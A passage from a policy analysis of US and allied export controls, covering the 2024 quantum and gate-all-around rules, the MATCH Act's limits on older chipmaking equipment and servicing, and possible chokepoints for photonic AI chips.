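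The risk is greater if officials lack expertise. NSCAI (2021), a federal commission on AI and national security, found that the responsible agencies had too few technical specialists to identify effective policies. It recommended controls on a few narrow chokepoints, coordinated with allies. Comments from industry could supply some of the missing expertise, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department now engages less with companies.

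Early controls can also harm the companies that the government wants to succeed. A start-up with few customers may lose foreign sales, investors and partners while its competitors abroad do not. Fear of breaking the rules can also keep companies from doing useful work. BIS has had to relax its controls several times so that American companies could help write international technical standards (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls Further Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*).

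Supporters of early listing can reply that a licence requirement cannot bring back know-how that has already left the country. The burden may also be smaller than companies fear, since the law requires licences only for embargoed countries and lets Commerce exempt many ordinary sales. In its 2018 notice, BIS said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, so universities could keep publishing their results.

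This reply is convincing when American companies know something that others do not. It is much weaker for photonic computing as a whole, because Chinese companies and universities design their own processors and China has its own production line for optical components. BIS can sometimes control foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. In June 2026, for example, it fined Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that the company produced in Germany and supplied to Huawei, Miller & Chevalier report. But a Chinese manufacturer could avoid these controls if its supply chain used no American technology or equipment.

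Two of the three factors in Section 1758, development abroad and the likely effect of a control, therefore count against a broad listing of photonic processors now. A narrow listing might still be justified if American companies develop specific know-how that China lacks, such as a method for keeping very large optical cores accurate. BIS could prepare by drafting a definition and asking the industry to test it, as it did with gate-all-around software, but this time before imposing any control.

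## The 2024 controls on quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors

BIS has already tried to control a kind of computer before anyone could sell it in large numbers. Its interim final rule of 6 September 2024 added 18 entries to the control list, 11 of them for quantum computers and related parts, materials and know-how. The rest cover the manufacture of gate-all-around transistors, tools for copying chips, metal 3D printers and engine coatings. No international group had adopted these controls, so BIS relied on allies to pass matching ones.

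### Gate-all-around transistors

In the fin-shaped transistors of most advanced chips, the gate covers the channel on three sides. As chipmakers shrink the transistor, the gate controls the current less well, and more current leaks through when the transistor is off. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wraps the gate around each one, which reduces the leakage. Wider sheets can also carry more current.

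A factory makes the sheets by laying down alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etching away the silicon-germanium from the side. The etching machine must remove the silicon-germanium while leaving the silicon almost untouched, so the rule requires a licence, whatever the destination, for machines that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

A new entry, 3E905, covers the know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, including "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step. It does not cover chip design files, machine maintenance or the vertical gate-all-around structures in 3D NAND flash. BIS had controlled some of the software for designing these transistors since 2022. Samsung was already making gate-all-around chips by that year, so the 2024 transistor controls came after commercial production had begun. The quantum controls came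 much earlier in that technology's development.

### Which quantum computers the rule covers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Many of its calculations use the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, which flips one qubit depending on the state of another. The rule combines the number of qubits with the average error of this gate.

| Working qubits | Covered if the average C-NOT error is |
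|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01 per cent or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1 per cent or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2 per cent or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3 per cent or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4 per cent or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5 per cent or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6 per cent or less |
| 2,000 or more | any |

BIS (2024) explained that neither number is enough by itself. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to enlarge than a big one with poor qubits, while a big machine can tolerate more errors because its spare qubits can correct them. Qubits count only if the operator can control them fully and connect any pair of them. The rule excludes quantum annealers, such as D-Wave's machines with thousands of qubits, which solve a narrower class of problems.

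A small difference in qubit count can determine whether the rule covers a quantum computer. Quantinuum says its Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an average two-qubit error of 0.079 per cent. That error is almost eight times the limit for machines with 34 to 99 qubits, so the rule does not cover Helios as a complete computer. With two more qubits and the same error rate, Helios would need a licence, because the limit in the next tier is 0.1 per cent. For larger machines, the qubit count alone rarely determines whether the rule applies. Network World's *QuEra claims quantum error correction breakthrough with 2-to-1 qubit ratio* (2026) lists IBM's Condor among the largest general-purpose quantum computers. Condor has 1,121 qubits, so the rule covers it only if its average error is 0.6 per cent or less.

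BIS said that 34 qubits at the specified error rate represented a high level of sophistication, but did not explain why it chose 34. Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of the quantum computing company IonQ, guessed in New Scientist's *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers* that the number marked the point where ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum one. He objected that a machine can be impossible to simulate and still have no practical use.

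The memory requirements fit this guess only loosely. A full simulation of *n* qubits stores 2ⁿ complex numbers, usually at 16 bytes each. Simulating 34 qubits therefore takes about 275 gigabytes, which a large server can hold, while simulating 50 takes about 18 petabytes, more than the memory of any single machine.

### Controlling the inputs

The rule also covers things that a laboratory needs in order to build a quantum computer:

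- Cooling systems that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin (a tenth of a degree above absolute zero) or below for more than 48 hours. Superconducting qubits work only at such temperatures.
- Cryogenic chips, meaning CMOS circuits designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below. Most quantum computers keep their control electronics outside the refrigerator and connect them by cables, but the cables become unmanageable as the number of qubits grows.
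- Amplifiers that work below 1 kelvin and add almost no noise, for reading the very faint signals from qubits.
- Probes that test whole wafers of qubit chips at low temperature, which speeds up development.
- Silicon and germanium purified to contain mostly isotopes without nuclear spin. The magnetic effects of other isotopes disturb qubits that store information in an electron's spin.

Controlling inputs makes sense when nobody knows what the finished product will look like. Companies are building qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms, light and electron spins, and any of these could become the dominant design. To define the finished computer, regulators have to predict its performance, but the inputs are already on sale with known specifications. BIS, for example, based its cooling limit on commercial refrigerators. Sellers of purified silicon and germanium normally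 supply a certificate of the isotope content, so an inspector can check a shipment without testing it. Buyers also need the inputs years before they have a large working machine, so refusing an export license for the inputs takes effect earlier than refusing one for the computer.

One drawback of controlling inputs is that ordinary science uses them too. BIS said that basic research tends to use the weakest coolers and large quantum computers the strongest, but admitted that the distinction was not clear-cut. Choosing which inputs to control also requires guessing which designs will matter. Among quantum computers, the inputs listed above mainly help those with qubits in very cold solid materials. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom computers depend more on lasers and vacuum equipment. The rule added no entries for either, although it does cover ion-trap chips specially designed for a computer above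 the thresholds.

### Licences for every country, with exceptions

The 2024 rule requires a licence to export most of these items to any country, including close allies, whereas many US export controls apply only to certain countries. BIS presumes it will approve exports to partner countries and refuse those to China, Russia and other countries in its restricted groups. It judges the rest case by case. The worldwide requirement makes it harder for a buyer to obtain a machine through a third country.

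The Bureau of Industry and Security can change the partner groups without amending the quantum entries. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into one of these groups, which appears to give quantum exports to the country a presumption of approval, but it kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips.

BIS created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) so that exporters could ship to allies without applying for a licence. The exception applies if the destination has equivalent controls on the same item. BIS decides eligibility item by item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for the coolers. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presented the exception as a way to encourage innovation among participating countries. The exception also gives other governments a commercial reason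 to adopt equivalent controls.

Sharing controlled know-how with foreign staff also counts as an export. More than half of US degrees in quantum-related subjects go to temporary residents, and BIS said that requiring licences for staff from China and other restricted countries would be "devastating" for progress in the field. It therefore issued a general licence, which employers can use without applying. Employers must report each year which staff from these countries received controlled quantum know-how and what it was for. When one of them leaves, the employer has 30 days to report where that person is going, if it knows. BIS can still require a licence for an individual whose access worries it.

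The terms for gate-all-around know-how are stricter than those for quantum know-how. The general licence covers staff from restricted countries only if they already had their jobs on 6 September 2024, so a chipmaker needs a licence to share the know-how with a new Chinese engineer, while a quantum company does not need one to share its own. The quantum rule therefore restricts the export of machines and parts from the United States much more than it restricts knowledge leaving with people.

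### How allies adopted matching controls

BIS proposed a control on quantum computers in 2021, but Lawfare reported that disagreements between departments and fear of damaging American companies delayed it. Spain adopted its controls in May 2023 and France in February 2024. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada also acted before the United States, with the same limits on qubits and errors.

The shared numbers probably came from talks within the Wassenaar Arrangement. A Belgian official told New Scientist that Belgium was following discussions there on the exact technical limits for quantum computers. The British government cited national security in refusing to release its reasons, according to Slashdot. Switzerland was less convinced that new lists were necessary, and a government spokesperson said it could already stop particular exports under existing powers.

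BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows how far the matching had gone by 2 December 2024, three months after the rule:

| Item | Partners with matching controls |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 |
| Cryogenic chips | 13 |
| Gate-all-around know-how | 13 |
| Very low-noise amplifiers | 8 |
| Cooling systems | 6 |
| Purified silicon and germanium | 5 |

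Seven partners qualified for quantum computers on the first day: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Denmark, Finland and Japan followed on 17 September, Norway in November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia in December. Six partners were enough to matter for cooling because they included Finland and the United Kingdom, where two of the leading makers, Bluefors and Oxford Instruments, are based.

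South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list, although Samsung and TSMC are among the few companies that can mass-produce gate-all-around chips. BIS reduced the disruption by letting American companies continue joint work there that had begun before the rule, but the permission did not cover new projects.

The European Union then moved from separate national lists to a common one, and since 15 November 2025 all its members have had to control quantum computers and several of their inputs. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that this was the first time the EU list had included emerging technologies that the international groups had not agreed on. The items are in a separate "500 series", which the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* says addresses risks on which EU members could reach unanimity but the groups could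 not. The EU added more chipmaking equipment and integrated circuits to the series in November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). A government that wanted to control photonic processors could now propose them for this list without needing Russia's consent in Wassenaar.

### Effects so far

The known effects of the controls are mostly legal. There is little public evidence on whether the controls have slowed China's quantum programmes or harmed research elsewhere. In 2024 BIS asked companies how many of their staff would need licences if it withdrew the general licence for quantum know-how, and whether they would move laboratories abroad. It has not withdrawn the licence, and the eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* shows that the reporting duty was still in force in June 2026. BIS should be able to learn from the reports how many people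 from restricted countries work with the technology, but not how many never applied for a job.

BIS expected the whole rule to lead to about 800 additional filings. It estimated that a licence application takes 29.6 minutes, so completing the forms would take at most about 400 hours in total. That total excludes legal advice, the technical work of classifying products, and waiting for a decision.

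European companies complain about the wait for licences. In October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium asked the EU to speed up licensing and to include South Korea in a general authorisation that would make individual licences unnecessary. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that the group gave no data on how long licences take. The request is good evidence that companies find the controls a nuisance, but it does not show how much business they have lost.

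The American thresholds do not appear to have moved, even though quantum computers have improved. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an undated copy of the entry, has the same eight tiers as the original rule. If the machines keep improving at the pace that brought Helios within two qubits of the limit, the rule will soon cover ordinary commercial products, and BIS will have to raise the thresholds or handle many more license applications.

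The US government has also restricted investment. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and notifiable transactions* sets out the rules that bar Americans from investing in certain Chinese technology companies, including those that develop quantum computers. The rules also cover makers of chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below, or that use graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes. Some alternatives to silicon are therefore already subject to investment limits, but the list of chips does not mention photonic processors.

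### What would carry over to other AI hardware

Superconducting logic would be the easiest alternative to control in the same way. The US control list already covers superconducting digital circuits if the delay of each gate multiplied by its power use is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules, and Josephson junctions are well below that limit. The 2024 rule also covers one common type of cooler that can reach the 4 kelvin these circuits need, if it can remove at least 1.5 watts of heat.

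The table of thresholds is the most useful model for controlling photonic and analogue chips. TPP requires a bit length, which these chips do not clearly have. BIS could instead set a speed limit for each level of measured accuracy, much as it set an error limit for each range of qubits. To match the present threshold of 4,800 TPP, it could control chips that perform 600 trillion operations a second with answers accurate to 8 bits, or 800 trillion at 6 bits. Exporters would need a standard accuracy test, because a chip's average accuracy could differ greatly between easy and hard calculations.

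The reporting duty would also work well for photonic know-how. A general licence with yearly reports would let companies keep their foreign engineers. The reports would show BIS where expertise was building up, giving it early warning even if it never refused anyone access.

The 2024 rule may have made photonic and analogue AI chips harder to cover. It removed an older entry for "neural network integrated circuits", which BIS considered unnecessary because 3A090 already covered AI chips. But the older entry described chips by their purpose and did not require digital processing units, so it might have applied to chips that 3A090 does not cover.

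Controls on inputs, such as the refrigerators used in quantum computers, would work poorly for photonic and analogue in-memory chips. Few customers outside physics laboratories need powerful refrigerators that work at 0.1 kelvin, but photonic processors use lasers, modulators and light sensors much like those in ordinary optical links. The US list covers some modulators for analogue signals, but only if they can work above 10 billion cycles a second. The small photonic processor that Meyer and colleagues built takes 2 to 4 billion samples a second, so a similar design could use slower modulators that need no licence under that entry. Analogue in-memory chips present the same problem because they can use the flash memory found in phones and laptops.

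Most leading makers of quantum coolers are in countries that cooperate with the United States, while China makes many of its own optical parts and exports them. Even so, by December 2024, fewer than half of the partners that controlled finished quantum computers had matching controls on coolers or purified materials. Persuading allies to restrict photonic inputs would probably be harder, since their companies already sell similar parts to data centres and telephone networks.

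## What it costs to restrict older chipmaking equipment

If China can design and build its own photonic or analogue chips, US controls on finished chips will do little to stop it from getting them. The United States and its allies would have to withhold the machines that make them, and many of these chips need only older machines. Unlike EUV machines, which only makers of the most advanced chips use, older machines also make the chips in cars and telephones. Chinese factories already have many of these machines, and companies in several countries sell more.

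In 2021, carmakers could not get enough mature-node chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cause the industry to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue. Withholding new chipmaking machines would not cause such a shortage immediately, because existing factories would keep running. A ban on spare parts and repairs could reduce output much sooner.

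### How old the machines would have to be

DUV lithography machines are mainly of two kinds, immersion and dry. An immersion machine has a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, where a dry machine has air, and the water lets it print finer patterns. Foundries generally need immersion machines for the finest layers of a chip at about 45 nanometres and below, but can use dry machines at 65 nanometres and above. A ban on immersion machines would therefore affect only some alternative hardware.

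| Chip or part | Process | Would a ban on immersion machines affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control chip of Lightelligence's PACE | 28 nm | Yes |
| Analogue in-memory chip of 2022 (76 million weights) | 40 nm | Probably |
| Analogue in-memory chip of 2025 (64,000 weights) | 65 nm | Probably not |
| Lightmatter's optical circuits | 90 nm | Probably not |
| Tsinghua's ACCEL | 180 nm, reportedly | No |

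To reach the last three, governments would have to restrict dry machines too. ASML sells these, but so do Nikon and Canon in Japan, and dealers trade used ones. China is also developing its own, and in September 2024 its industry ministry promoted one with a resolution of 65 nanometres or better. The older the equipment a ban covered, the more ordinary products it would affect and the more easily China could find another supplier.

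### The MATCH Act

No government has proposed a ban on that scale. The closest is the MATCH Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in April 2026 to limit China's production of conventional advanced chips. It does not mention photonic or analogue processors and would affect them only incidentally.

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would have restricted equipment sales in two ways. First, it would have stopped sales of certain machines to any factory in China, except existing factories that foreign companies own. These machines included every immersion machine, along with other equipment that China does not make in large volume to the market leader's standard. Second, it would have cut off particular Chinese factories from almost all equipment under US jurisdiction, however old.

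Both restrictions extended to servicing, which the bill defined very broadly. It included installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

The bill would have given allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would have applied its own rules to their companies, and the bill would have extended US authority to foreign goods with any controlled American content.

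Toolmakers in the United States and abroad objected, and Baumgartner offered a narrower version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | Original bill, 2 April | Substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Machines named for a countrywide ban | Immersion lithography, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, tools for vertical connections through silicon | Immersion lithography, plus items already on certain control lists |
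| Chinese factories covered | Advanced-node factories; SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners; Chinese toolmakers | Advanced-node factories; sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that the US already restricts; Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with no policy of refusal |
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |

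The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute, with further amendments, 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Commentators still often give the allies' deadline as 150 days. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published after the vote, gives that figure and describes the House and Senate bills as identical in substance.

### Status on 9 December 2026

Supporters have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to complete by the end of the year. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the Act was too broad and might have to wait until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until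 2027* (2026).

House Republicans then published a text of the defence bill. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold to users in the United States, and would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most advanced chips. The report does not mention chipmaking equipment, so it is unclear whether the bill included the MATCH Act on that date.

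### Side effects on photonic and analogue chips

The substitute would make it harder for China to build new 28- and 40-nanometre lines, because these need immersion machines. It also appears to require a licence to service these machines anywhere in China outside existing foreign-owned factories. A company like Lightelligence could still have its control chips made on existing lines, but those lines might become less reliable and more expensive to run. The substitute would hardly affect the optical parts, and the machines specific to photonics are a separate problem.

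One of the committee's cuts, cryogenic etching equipment, matters for analogue in-memory computing. Makers of 3D NAND flash use these machines to etch deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, which lets them build memory with more layers. The chip that IBM and Micron described in November stores its weights in this kind of flash. The original bill would have stopped any new Chinese-owned flash factory from buying the machines from abroad. The substitute would still block sales to the restricted sites of YMTC, China's main flash maker, but might not block sales to a new company.

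### What the toolmakers could lose

The five largest toolmakers all depend heavily on sales to China. The figures below come from their annual reports. The last column is each company's research spending multiplied by China's share of its sales, a rough measure of the research that Chinese customers pay for.

| Company | Financial year ending | China's share of sales | Research spending | Research in proportion to China sales |
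|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | December 2024 | 36% | €4.3 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Applied Materials | October 2025 | 30% | $3.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Lam Research | June 2025 | 34% | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| KLA | June 2025 | 33% | $1.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | March 2025 | Just over 40% | ¥250 billion | About ¥100 billion |

The last column adds up to roughly $4.5 billion a year, which is close to the most the companies could cut from research if they lost every Chinese customer and reduced research in line with sales. The MATCH Act would cost them much less, because it would leave many sales of older equipment unaffected and the American companies already cannot supply the most restricted factories.

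Research budgets also do not simply follow Chinese sales. China's share of Applied Materials' sales fell from 37 to 30 per cent between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, yet the company's research spending rose from $3.2 billion to $3.6 billion. Lam and KLA also spent more on research as China's share of their sales fell. This is weak evidence that a ban would be harmless, because demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere was growing fast and Lam's and KLA's Chinese sales barely fell in dollars. Losing Chinese customers in a downturn would hurt these companies much more.

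IO+ reported in October that the Act put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. In December it estimated China's share of the company's revenue at about a fifth, down from 36 per cent in 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling machines. ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, so $9 billion a year would be practically all its Chinese business. Losing that much would be plausible only if the ban also covered dry machines and servicing everywhere, which the substitute does not propose.

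Banning dry lithography machines to restrict photonic chips would also put most of the remaining sales at risk. It would hurt Nikon and Canon, which have little or no share of the market for more advanced machines.

### Chinese factories and toolmakers

China already has a large share of the world's mature-node capacity. In October 2023 the research firm TrendForce estimated that share at 29 per cent and expected it to reach 33 per cent by 2027. It later raised its 2027 forecast to 39 per cent. An equipment ban could slow this growth, but it would not remove the factories China has already built.

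Some governments and chipmakers would welcome slower growth in China's production of mature-node chips. They accuse China of subsidising these chips so heavily that factories elsewhere cannot compete. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found China's policy unreasonable and announced tariffs on Chinese chips from June 2027. Makers of cars and appliances, though, benefit from cheap Chinese chips, and a ban on the equipment would raise their costs.

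Chinese toolmakers would gain from a ban. NAURA, the largest, increased its revenue from 6.1 billion yuan in 2020 to 29.8 billion in 2024, and AMEC, which specialises in etching machines, increased its revenue from 2.3 billion to 9.1 billion. US controls were only one reason for this growth, since China also subsidised the industry and Chinese chipmakers were expanding. NAURA's revenue is still about a seventh of Applied Materials'.

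The original bill named both companies as threats, and the substitute would cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign equipment and components, which could slow them down. But the Act would also give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to buy from domestic toolmakers. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though the companies might struggle to make enough. Chinese lithography machines are much further behind. A ban would therefore work best on immersion machines, for which China has no good substitute, and worst on the older, simpler equipment that many alternative chips need.

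### Servicing as leverage

Supporters of the Act point out that the same immersion machine can make 28-nanometre chips for cars and, with repeated exposures, 7-nanometre chips for AI. A rule that covers only advanced factories therefore depends on knowing what each factory does with its machines. A countrywide ban is easier to enforce. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, describes the original bill as covering immersion machines for both advanced and older chips.

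Supporters' best argument is that restricting servicing would give governments influence over machines that China already has. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at customers' factories full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. According to ChinaTalk, some experts think China's most advanced factories would have no working foreign machines within a year if this servicing stopped.

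That estimate is disputed, and it looks too certain. Most of the engineers are Chinese and live in China, so factories could hire them directly. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in DUV machines, for example, come mainly from Cymer, which ASML owns, and from Gigaphoton in Japan. But China has its own laser maker, RSLaser, and unauthorised suppliers copy many other parts. A servicing ban would probably make immersion lines slower and less reliable without shutting them all down. It would affect older dry machines even less, because they are simpler and used parts for them are easier to find.

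The Act would also close a gap between the rules for American companies and those for their foreign competitors. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA may not service machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may. ChinaTalk estimates that this work provides up to 25 per cent of a company's income, which seems far too high for ASML. Its servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in about €6.5 billion in 2024, or 23 per cent of its sales, so the Chinese part must have been much smaller.

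TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes how allies' sales rules differ. The Netherlands bans exports of EUV machines to China and requires licences for some of the more advanced immersion machines. Japan has controlled 23 categories of equipment since July 2023. The United States also restricts particular Chinese companies and factories. Even an opponent of the Act could reasonably want these rules to match, because when they differ, an American company loses a sale and China still gets an equivalent machine.

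### Retaliation

China has answered earlier controls by withholding minerals. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban about a year later during a trade truce. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could reduce US output by $3.4 billion. Such a ban would affect photonics companies, among others, because many lasers contain gallium and many light sensors contain germanium.

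China can also withhold mature-node chips. In October 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government intervened in the company. Honda had to cut car production in North America. Nexperia's chips are cheap and technically simple, but carmakers could not quickly approve replacements.

It is uncertain how China would respond to the MATCH Act. Freifeld of Reuters reported in April that China's embassy in Washington said the country would "safeguard its rights and interests". ChinaTalk suggests that a law from Congress might provoke less retaliation than a decision by the president, because the president could tell Chinese negotiators that the administration did not control the law. But ChinaTalk accepts that China might restrict rare earths either way. The risk of retaliation would probably grow with the number of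 Chinese factories affected, so a ban on older machines would be more provocative than one limited to advanced factories.

### Objections from the Netherlands and other allies

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may export. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that it lobbied against the Act in June and formally rejected it in November, citing national sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due to hold further talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

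Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has an industry to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls did not leak. Supporters of the Act would dispute the second claim, because ASML can still service machines that it could no longer sell to the same factory. Both sides can be right, since the Dutch may be enforcing their rules well even though those rules allow more than the American ones.

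Forcing allies to comply has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the comparison is only partly fair, because the United States has negotiated over chipmaking equipment for years and the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American authority over it. It also expects the Act to cause less resentment among allies than other recent disputes, such as the one over American threats to annex Greenland.

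The allies' resistance to the MATCH Act suggests they would also resist a wider ban. The Act concerns machines that SMIC has already used to make 7-nanometre chips, and the United States has still not persuaded the Dutch government to accept it. Restricting dry machines as well would mean asking the Netherlands and Japan to give up more sales to guard against a shift to photonic or analogue chips that may never happen.

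## What it costs to restrict photonic chip equipment

In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2024) asked the Commerce Department to investigate leading Chinese photonics companies and to consider adding photonic equipment and products to the control list. They argued that silicon photonics, which means building optical components on silicon wafers with ordinary chipmaking methods, could make the October 2022 chip controls pointless.

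The committee's argument partly undermines its request. The committee quoted the president of SinTone, a Beijing photonics company, who said that China could make photonic chips with materials and equipment it already had. If that is true, refusing to export more equipment would achieve little.

### How well the letter's evidence holds up

The committee wrote that the control list might not mention photonic equipment or products. It thought some equipment probably fell under 6A005, the entry for lasers, but that photonic chips probably fell under no entry. The committee was right on the main point, since no entry names photonic processors, but the list already covered some fast optical modulators and the reactors that grow crystals for semiconductor lasers.

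The letter gives poor support for its most striking number. The committee said some experts believe that photonic chips can compute 1,000 times faster than existing electronic designs. Its footnote cites the Jamestown Foundation's *Illuminating the Future* (2024), which took the figure from an article on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. The economist Chen Wenling had used the same figure in March 2023. Neither the committee nor the foundation names the experts, the chips they compared or the task. The foundation separately reports a 1,000-fold gain for a chip from City University of Hong Kong, but that chip processes analogue microwave signals, such as those in radar, which is a different task from running a language model.

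The committee also cited CSIS several times without mentioning that CSIS judged photonic chips unlikely to replace electronic ones soon. It stated that SinTone had built China's first photonic production line in 2023, although CSIS had called that line's status unclear and the Jamestown Foundation considered Shanghai Jiao Tong University's line the first.

A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the department had received the letter and would "respond through the appropriate channels" (Nellis, 2024, *US lawmakers urge review of China threat from photonics technology*). The committee had asked for a briefing by 1 December 2024. No fuller answer appears to be public.

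### Possible chokepoints in production

A control on equipment works best when few companies sell the machine, China cannot replace it, and other industries do not need it. No step in making a photonic chip uses a machine that clearly meets all three conditions.

| Step | Leading suppliers outside China | Could China do without imports? | Distinctive enough to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Soitec, Shin-Etsu | Largely | No, phone chips use similar wafers |
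| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Yes, with machines it already has | No |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Mostly | No |
| Lasers | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric | Not for the best ones | Partly, but optical links need them too |
| Packaging | ficonTEC (Chinese-owned), Mycronic | Largely | The machines are, but China has many |
| Testing | Keysight, FormFactor | Not for the fastest instruments | Partly, but optical links need them too |

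Most silicon photonics starts with a silicon-on-insulator wafer, in which a layer of glass under the silicon keeps light from leaking out. The French company Soitec leads this market, but it licensed its method to a Shanghai company, Simgui, years ago. The Shanghai Jiao Tong line uses a different material, thin-film lithium niobate. NanoLN, a company in the Chinese city of Jinan, supplies it to research groups around the world, so Western laboratories would suffer if China stopped exporting it.

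Lithography and etching tools are even less promising targets for controls. Older scanners can print optical components, though better ones help because they print smoother edges, which scatter less light. For research chips, China could also use electron-beam machines, which draw patterns directly onto the wafer but are too slow for mass production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* examines one such Chinese machine, Xizhi, which officials say can draw lines 8 nanometres wide, and questions how much it adds to China's capacity to build chipmaking tools. Lithium niobate is difficult to etch smoothly, but factories do it with general-purpose plasma machines, and the Chinese toolmakers NAURA and AMEC sell similar ones.

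China depends most on imports for lasers. Silicon barely emits light, so manufacturers usually add lasers made from indium phosphide, a crystal grown in special reactors. Cignal AI, a research firm that tracks the optical industry, notes that most high-end lasers come from outside China. The country is trying to catch up. Wccftech's *China Claims A Breakthrough In Silicon Photonics* reports that JFS Laboratory, a state-funded centre in Wuhan with 8.2 billion yuan of initial funding, has lit a laser built into a silicon chip. That is still far from reliable mass production. But a prototype needs only a few lasers, so a control would have to stop even small shipments to hold back research.

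Packaging machines are much more specialised. They have to align fibres, lasers and chips to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. ficonTEC, a leading maker, builds its machines in Germany, but the Chinese company RoboTechnik bought it in 2025. Germany could still restrict exports of the machines, but RoboTechnik already has access to ficonTEC's know-how.

Test equipment may be the best remaining chokepoint. Photonic components are very sensitive to temperature and small manufacturing errors, and Chinese experts cited by the Jamestown Foundation say that large circuits will need precise real-time fault detection and repair. American companies lead in the fastest instruments and in probes that test optical chips before a factory cuts the wafer. But makers of optical links buy the same equipment, and Chinese companies such as Semight sell competing instruments.

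Any control would also come too late for the machines China has already installed. Shanghai Jiao Tong University began equipping its line in Wuxi in January 2024. That September, TrendForce (2024) reported that the line was due to make 10,000 wafers a year and to offer a design kit and manufacturing to outside customers. European countries are building lines too. MERICS mentions a Dutch pilot line and a Belgian start-up, Thema Foundries, that plans to convert the country's last chip factory to photonics. European governments would have to restrict toolmakers' sales to China while keeping the same machines available for their own projects.

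### American dependence on Chinese optical modules

The United States is also vulnerable in photonics, because its AI data centres depend on Chinese optical modules (transceivers) for their fibre links. Cignal AI estimates that Chinese companies receive about 60 per cent of worldwide revenue from optical components for data centres. The largest, Innolight, earned $2.6 billion from these components in the first quarter of 2026, or 34 per cent of the market. American hyperscalers account for more than 60 per cent of its business.

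Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives Innolight a smaller share for 2025, about 27 per cent. It gives Chinese companies the same combined share, 60 per cent, and estimates that they ship nearly two-thirds of all modules.

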